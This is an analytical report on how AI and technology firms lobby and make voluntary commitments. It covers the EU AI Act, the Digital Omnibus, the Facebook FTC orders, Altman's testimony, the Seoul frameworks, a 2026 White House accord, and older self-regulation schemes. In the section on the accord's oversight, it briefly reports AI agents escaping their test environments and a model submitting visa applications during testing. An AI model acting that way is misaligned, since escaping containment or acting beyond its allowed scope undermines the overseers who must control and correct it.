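The most serious attempt to weaken the rules for general-purpose models came from inside the Council. In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, an approach they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have published information about their models but at first faced no penalties for breaking the codes.

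The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population, so they needed only one more country, however small.

France wanted to protect Mistral, a young AI company in Paris, and Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and owned a stake in the company. He argued publicly that the Act could kill Mistral. This is a clear case of the revolving door, but the French government also wanted a national AI industry and might have taken the same position without him.

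The negotiators reached a deal in December after more than 30 hours of talks. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, though the duties are lighter for some open-source models. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

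The three governments failed to remove the binding rules, but the compromise applied the main safety duties only to the most powerful models. The Parliament had wanted some of these duties to apply to all foundation models. In February 2024, soon after the governments had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Several members of the Parliament complained that they had made concessions to a European champion that was about to partner with a large American company.

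The AI Act is still stronger than the American state laws that followed it. Its threshold is a tenth of California's, and it allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or which risks are serious enough to count. A code of practice provides that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, two months late.

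Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the leading developers had their own meetings with the code's drafters, while other participants did not. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of a powerful model had to assess. The final code lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That change suited the companies, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to focus on catastrophes.

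The final text of the code usually requires developers of the most powerful models to have outside experts test them, which California's SB 53 does not. This is stronger than one might have expected, because Dür and colleagues found that businesses do better when the Parliament has a limited role, and the Parliament had no vote on the code.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, points out that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the law. Only official technical standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

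### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved the AI part on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)).

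Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, now have until December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, a one-year delay. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, adds that the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission can write separate AI safety requirements for machines instead.

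There is good evidence that companies influenced the package. The Commission held five workshops to prepare it, and LobbyControl counts 114 companies and only nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, but proposed a delay four months later. LobbyControl also finds that the wider package, which would loosen privacy rules too, closely matches the demands of technology trade associations.

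The official reason for the delay, that technical standards were late, is also a real one. Companies need these standards to know how to comply, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, according to the Parliament's researchers. Enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have meant penalising companies for failing to meet requirements before the standards explaining them were finished. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also persuaded many politicians that regulation was holding back Europe's economy.

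The lack of finished standards explains the delay better than it explains the machinery exemption, which continues after the standards arrive. Not every change helped companies. After a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also gave companies a shorter extension for marking AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

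Some critics think the package did too little for business. Meta said the wider Omnibus "falls significantly short". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Most of the high-risk requirements remain in the law, so for now the industry has mainly gained time, which it could use to lobby for another delay.

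The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, although the companies' letter had asked for a pause there too. As of December 2026, the main parts of the Act apply as follows, based on the Parliament's timeline, the Council's statement, European Commission's *AI Act* and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026):

| Rule | Start date | Applies in December 2026? |
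|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Yes |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems released since August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
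| The same marks, for older systems | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | No |

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, so it is too early to judge how well it enforces those rules.

### Is it easier because the companies are foreign?

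Most of the largest technology companies are American, so Europe may regulate them more readily simply because it has less to lose. Of the six companies the Commission first put under the Digital Markets Act, in 2023, five are American and one, ByteDance, is Chinese. Booking, which the Commission added in 2024, is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. Congress seems to behave similarly, since its toughest recent law on a single platform targeted Chinese-owned TikTok.

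The fact that these laws affect foreign companies can't fully explain why they pass. The GDPR applies to every European bank, hospital and shop, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will bind many European manufacturers. Dür and colleagues studied laws on many subjects, most of which affected European businesses, and still found that business did worse than citizen groups. The EU has no filibuster or presidential veto, which helps any law with broad majority support, whether it binds foreign or European companies.

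Whether a law affects European companies helps explain what it contains, because those companies, unlike Google, can get help from a government that votes in the Council. The Digital Markets Act, which hardly affects European companies, kept its central ban. France and Germany tried to soften the AI Act when they had developers of their own to protect, and European industrial companies were among those that asked for the delay the Omnibus granted.

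Being foreign can protect a company from enforcement. The United States can answer a fine on Google with tariffs on European goods, which would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with search engines. No government could retaliate that way on behalf of Mistral, a French AI company. If Europe had its own Google, the EU would probably have written a weaker Digital Markets Act, but could have enforced it with less fear of a trade war.

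## Do technology companies keep the commitments they make to legislators?

Technology companies keep many of the commitments they make to legislators and governments, especially those that are easy to meet and easy for outsiders to check. Their record is worse on commitments that would delay a product or reveal how well they protect their systems. Often nobody can tell whether a company has kept a commitment, because it is vaguely worded and no one is responsible for checking.

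Suppose an AI developer tells a Senate committee in January that it will publish a safety plan by June. If it publishes nothing by then, it has broken its promise. If it publishes two pages of generalities, it has arguably kept the promise, since nobody specified what the plan had to contain. If it announces in April that it no longer believes in such plans, it has openly changed its mind, and legislators can respond, although they may already have shelved a bill because of the promise.

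### Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission

Facebook's privacy promises became legally binding in 2012. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had accused the company of deceiving its users. For example, people could choose to share information only with friends, but apps that those friends used could still collect it. Facebook settled without a fine by accepting a consent order, which the FTC could enforce with fines if the company violated it. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed. It also required outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years.

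Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, missed the biggest failure. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that collected data about them and their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data. Facebook knew about this by the end of 2015, but PwC reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

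In April 2018, after newspapers had revealed the Cambridge Analytica affair, Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for about ten hours over two days. He told senators that the real question was "what is the right regulation", and agreed to send Senator Lindsey Graham some proposals. Facebook's shares rose 4.5 percent on the first day. Facebook and several other companies had each given $200,000 to fight Alastair Mactaggart's privacy initiative in California. Facebook withdrew from that campaign on the second day of testimony.

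Zuckerberg also made specific promises, which Facebook kept. He said more than 20,000 people would be working on security and content review by the end of the year, and the company later reported 30,000. He promised to investigate apps that had collected a lot of data, and by September 2019 Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of them. These measures cost money, but they didn't threaten the advertising business.

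In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. According to the FTC, the violations began within months of the order. In December 2012, for instance, Facebook removed a notice warning users that their friends' apps could collect their data, but the apps kept collecting it. Facebook settled without admitting the violations. If the FTC was right, Facebook broke a legally binding promise, and the penalty came almost seven years after the order.

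The fine was by far the FTC's largest for a privacy violation, but equalled only about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters objected that it left the company's business model unchanged and shielded its executives. A new order required a privacy committee of independent directors and made Zuckerberg personally certify that the company was complying. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then Meta, had violated this order too, but Meta disputed the allegation.

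In March 2019, after testifying to Congress, Zuckerberg called for privacy laws modelled on the European Union's. But Facebook and other companies had been lobbying since 2018 for a federal privacy law that would override California's, and Facebook's federal lobbying budget rose from $12.6 million in 2018 to about $20 million in 2021. The lobbying did not contradict Zuckerberg's testimony, because he had said he would accept the right regulation, which left him free to oppose any bill he thought was wrong.

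### Altman asks for a licensing agency

Sam Altman went further than Zuckerberg when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence if the developer broke safety rules. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits.

Senators received Altman warmly. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Altman had been at a dinner with about 60 members of the House the previous evening.

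Others at the hearing were more cautious. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, worried that burdensome rules might keep out small competitors. Altman had partly anticipated that concern by asking senators to spare smaller companies, open-source models and small research projects.

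Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for AI in a legislative outline in September 2023, but Congress never enacted it. In 2024 OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills on AI standards, research and education, none of which would have created a licensing system. It also opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

Altman testified again in May 2025, before a different Senate committee. This time he said that requiring government approval before releasing a powerful model would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch".

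Altman publicly changed his position, but he didn't break a promise, because he hadn't promised to keep supporting a licensing agency. He may have had good reasons, since Chinese developers had nearly caught up and he might have come to think licensing would slow only American companies. Or he may have proposed the agency because it sounded responsible and Congress was unlikely to adopt it. OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Brussels doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone could sincerely want both lighter rules for GPT-3 and licences for much more powerful models.

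### Who else testified, and what they told senators

Altman's first testimony opened a series of six hearings on AI, which Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed by sorting passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". This is an overstatement, because the paper's own appendix puts only eight of the 21 witnesses solely in that category:

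| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |
| State government | 1 |

The industry was better represented at the hearings that mattered most, the first three, which were about general rules for AI. Of the nine people who testified at them, five were executives, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, and two others had ties to both industry and universities. By Leach's classification, no witness in the whole series came from a consumer group or a labour union.

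Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because they will build American values into it. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer but that they couldn't yet. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

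These ideas made some policies look reasonable and others look hopeless. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. The head of the company Deep Media contrasted a state-led Chinese approach, a rights-based European one and a market-driven American one, and warned against the Chinese one. Altman described a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that society could adapt, and building a very powerful system in secret, but did not list slowing down as an option.

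Leach's method can show that senators and executives used the same arguments, but not that the senators got them from the executives. Blumenthal had probably heard before May 2023 that AI might cure cancer. The hearings also included witnesses who disagreed with the companies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal said there that he didn't think a pause would happen, which Leach treats as a belief that AI is inevitable. But Blumenthal compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, which is also an argument for regulation.

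### The 2023 White House commitments

Two months after Altman's first testimony, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and nine more joined over the following year. Each company made eight commitments, which included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and helping people to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues.

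*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) measured compliance by scoring each of the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Apple had also signed last, a year after the first group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores depend on public disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, and companies have good reasons to withhold security details that could help thieves. Likewise, OpenAI's 83 percent reflects that it disclosed more than the others did, not that it kept 83 percent of its promises. Outsiders mostly had to take its disclosures on trust.

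The researchers found much of the wording too vague to establish what a company had to do. Some commitments, such as the one to help use AI against society's greatest challenges, are almost impossible to break. The White House also had not set up any way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. After two years, it was still highly uncertain from public information how far companies had fulfilled their commitments, according to the study. The White House did better in 2024 with a separate set of commitments on sexual images, which followed some of the practices the researchers recommend.

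Companies clearly kept some of the 2023 commitments. They had promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum within a week. The six companies that scored highest in the study, each with at least 60 percent, were the forum's six members at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic let American and British government institutes test some of their models before release in 2024, which went beyond what any American law required.

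### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more precise promises, and 20 had signed by the following year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main ones. Signatories would assess their models' risks, including before release, and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

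This commitment required companies to publish a framework by a deadline, so outsiders could check whether they kept it. According to the same paper, eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had missed the deadline and still hadn't published a framework as of November 2025.

Elon Musk's xAI also missed its own deadline. It published a draft just before the Paris summit and said it would have a revised version within three months, but it took six.

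The other 12 companies published frameworks of varying quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all of them scored low. The researchers allow that this may be natural in a young industry, but they also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework without becoming any easier to hold to account.

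Vague wording also made it hard to determine whether companies had broken their commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. Under the Seoul text, companies are supposed to be open about how they apply their frameworks, but the text sets no deadline for reporting after a release and doesn't specify whether an experimental release counts.

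### Promises that companies rewrite

Most of the frameworks consist of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add certain safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Some of these commitments require little. At the highest of Nvidia's five risk levels, for instance, an independent committee must approve a detailed assessment, and Nvidia cites its own AI ethics committee as an example of such a committee.

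Companies have acted on some if-then commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required. OpenAI did much the same for an agent it released in July. Both companies spent money and restricted their products because of rules they had written themselves.

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. About a week before Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, it narrowed them so that its security no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could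 guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping wouldn't help anyone if its competitors carried on.

These companies announced their changes, and a policy they could never revise would soon be out of date. Still, the promises were supposed to matter most when keeping them became expensive, and competition is the most predictable reason for that to happen. Critics could also argue that Anthropic's change conflicts with its Seoul commitments, though Anthropic could answer that those commitments let each company choose its own thresholds.

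Companies can also change a promise less openly, by reinterpreting it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, had never received anything close to that amount. When senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise, Altman said it was committed to devoting at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company". That target is much easier to meet, because it could include routine work such as filtering ChatGPT's answers.

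### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the day the Senate's talks on an AI safety law stalled, President Trump announced a new voluntary agreement. He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that they attended the meeting and declined to sign the new agreement.

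Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four steps that companies should take for their frontier models:

1. Set up internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
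2. Create an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the board of directors the job of reviewing reports from all of these people and making sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

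Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. The accord has no legal force and, as signed, carried no penalties or timetable. Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Rugaber and colleagues note that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord may therefore change less than it seemed to at the ceremony. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor they interviewed, thought it balanced innovation and regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei said at the event that how to address the risks was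 "still under discussion".

The four steps resemble the FTC's requirements for Facebook, which included internal controls, an outside assessor and, after 2019, a committee of independent directors. Facebook's outside assessor approved the company's controls during a serious failure. But the FTC could take Facebook to court, and nobody can do that to a company for breaking the accord.

#### Who oversees it?

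At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. Five days later he named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and Stan reports that it has no budget and no authority from Congress.

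The task force can't fine anyone, but one of its leaders, Ferguson, runs the FTC, which can investigate companies. The FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The investigation gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to cooperate with Ferguson, but it could also make an evaluator more cautious about working with the companies.

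The task force first acted in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It has also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On October 15 it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

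Technical experts at a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models could check companies' claims. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the same officials negotiate with the companies and supervise the testers, they may be reluctant to publicise a test showing that the accord isn't working.

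#### The first deadlines

The accord got dates on December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
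| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no such timetable. By January, outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, if the companies or the White House disclose it. The later items are harder to check because companies can probably decide for themselves what counts as a minimum standard, and the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

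The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all of its own deadlines by the end of January without anyone having audited a model. The task force's 120 days end about two weeks later.

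## When do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

Companies are most likely to act on a voluntary commitment when outsiders can check whether they have kept it and a regulator can punish them if they haven't. The best evidence comes from industries older than AI. The American nuclear industry's scheme is the leading success, the chemical industry's had mixed results, and most online advertisers never kept their promise to let people opt out of tracking.

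### Why a company would volunteer

A pledge can pay for itself by making a law less likely. Let c be the cost of the pledge, L the cost of the law to the company, p the chance of the law without the pledge and q the chance with it. The pledge is worth making if:

c < (p − q) × L

If a company faces a 40 percent chance of a rule that would cost it $500 million, its expected cost is $200 million. A pledge that lowers the chance to 25 percent lowers the expected cost to $125 million, so the pledge is worth up to $75 million to the company, whether or not it makes anyone safer. If legislators can't tell useful pledges from useless ones, the company does better to make a useless pledge that costs $1 million than a useful one that costs $60 million.

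In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model firms that first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If it does, the two sides compete to influence the law. Firms can avoid this contest by restraining themselves just enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

The public gets less protection from voluntary measures than the law would have provided, but it can still end up better off. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and winning it would take a $30 million campaign, for a net gain of $70 million. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth $75 million, the law would add only $25 million, so the $30 million campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public is then $5 million better off than if it had fought and won. The firms gain too, as long as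 the voluntary measures cost them less than the law and the lobbying would have.

But the public has to know what the pledge is worth, and the firms have to stick to it. If the protection seems to be worth $75 million but is worth only $10 million, the public has given up a net gain of $70 million for one of $10 million. Firms could also keep the pledge until legislators lose interest and then drop it.

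Some evidence supports both halves of the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced their toxic emissions when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. This isn't a clean test, because those members could also have put pressure on firms directly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. The experiments didn't test whether a legislature would actually drop a bill.

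### The temptation to cheat

A company that spends $1 million announcing the $60 million pledge and then does nothing saves $59 million. If it gets caught, the chance of the rule might rise from 25 to 60 percent, adding $175 million to the company's expected costs. Cheating therefore pays if the chance of getting caught is below about one in three.

The temptation is stronger when several companies face the same law. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company would therefore like the others to do the expensive work, which is Olson's problem again, now among the firms.

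### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices but no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but they decided how much and how. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust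 law often limits how harshly competitors can punish one another.

Some scholars thought this could work anyway. Executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, adopt their peers' values, or learn from them how to cut pollution more cheaply. Others expected dirty companies to join for the good publicity and change nothing.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical plants, using emissions data from 1987 to 1996 that companies had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant with others of its size and type.

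Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that was a weak test because few companies joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. So the study found no sign that membership made companies better, but it doesn't establish that membership made them worse. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme may not have caused.

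Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later used more years of data and found worse results. They tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, partly by using membership of the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

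Yet the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that participation in the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. That estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution pushed companies to join but didn't affect accidents in any other way. When they instead matched plants in the programme with similar plants outside it, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

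Companies probably took accidents more seriously because they had more to lose from them. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while the neighbours may never notice slightly higher emissions. King and Lenox similarly argue that the programme was meant to protect the chemical companies' reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch, by contrast, are protecting the fish they depend on.

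The programme eventually became stricter. From 2005 it required every participant to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### Promises to a regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The reported violations tend to be fairly minor, and more often concern paperwork than emissions. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which industrial facilities followed through after promising to police themselves in this way.

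Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor record of obeying the law, so self-regulation was least effective for the companies that most needed to improve. They were also less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the theory that threats produce good behaviour. Companies may sign promises because of a threat but keep them because they are regularly inspected. Companies that volunteered without a threat may also have been more conscientious to begin with. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

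### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a person's activity across the internet. One of its inventors recalled that the first version took only a few minutes to build. Getting advertisers to honor it was harder, because the signal was only a request.

The advertisers promised to cooperate in February 2012, on the day the Obama administration proposed a privacy bill of rights. The White House announced that leading internet companies and advertising networks were "committing to use Do Not Track technology", as quoted by W3C (2012), the web standards body. The companies that agreed delivered nearly 90 percent of advertisements based on people's online behaviour, according to Arnold & Porter's *Consumers to Control Industry's Cookie Appetite* (2012). Their trade coalition, the Digital Advertising Alliance, expected to have the system working within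 nine months.

Fourteen months later, Justin Brookman told senators that only "a handful" of third-party companies responded to the signal in any way (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2013). Brookman was a privacy advocate, but he also edited the draft standard and knew the negotiations well. Advertisers and advocates were still arguing about what counted as tracking. Some participants wanted to let companies keep collecting individual browsing records for market research and hold them for a year or more.

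Advertisers had promised to respect a Do Not Track choice that users made themselves, so they had a fair complaint when Microsoft turned the setting on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Trade associations then told their members that they could ignore signals from that browser. But most companies also ignored signals from other browsers, which Microsoft's decision doesn't explain.

Pfeifle reported that the Digital Advertising Alliance left the Do Not Track talks in 2013, writing that it no longer believed they could produce a workable solution. According to Hoyt (2020), *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, Twitter stopped honouring the signal in 2017, and the standards group closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. By then, about 23 percent of American adults had turned the setting on, mostly to no effect.

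IAPP's *Do Not Track considered a failed experiment* notes that companies faced no fine for ignoring Do Not Track, while a telemarketer could be fined $16,000 for violating the Do Not Call list. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Do Not Track*, people had "floated" the signal "as an alternative to regulation". The episode fits Maxwell and colleagues' theory, since the companies had less reason to keep the promise once the threat of a privacy law faded. It doesn't prove the promise stopped a law, because Congress has had many other reasons for failing to pass one.

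California later gave legal force to a similar signal, Global Privacy Control. Its 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal violates the state's privacy act, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking. The legal duty probably helped, but many companies still disobeyed it. In an early test described in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, only 54 of 464 websites, or 12 percent, opted users out when they received the signal. In a different sample in December 2023, 44 percent did. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues still considered compliance low in April 2024 and called for better enforcement.

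### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania frightened the public and the rest of the industry. Within a year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

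King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had only a few dozen companies, which made it easier for them to watch one another. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so a power company with a local monopoly could share its safety methods, or close a reactor for repairs, without losing customers to a rival.

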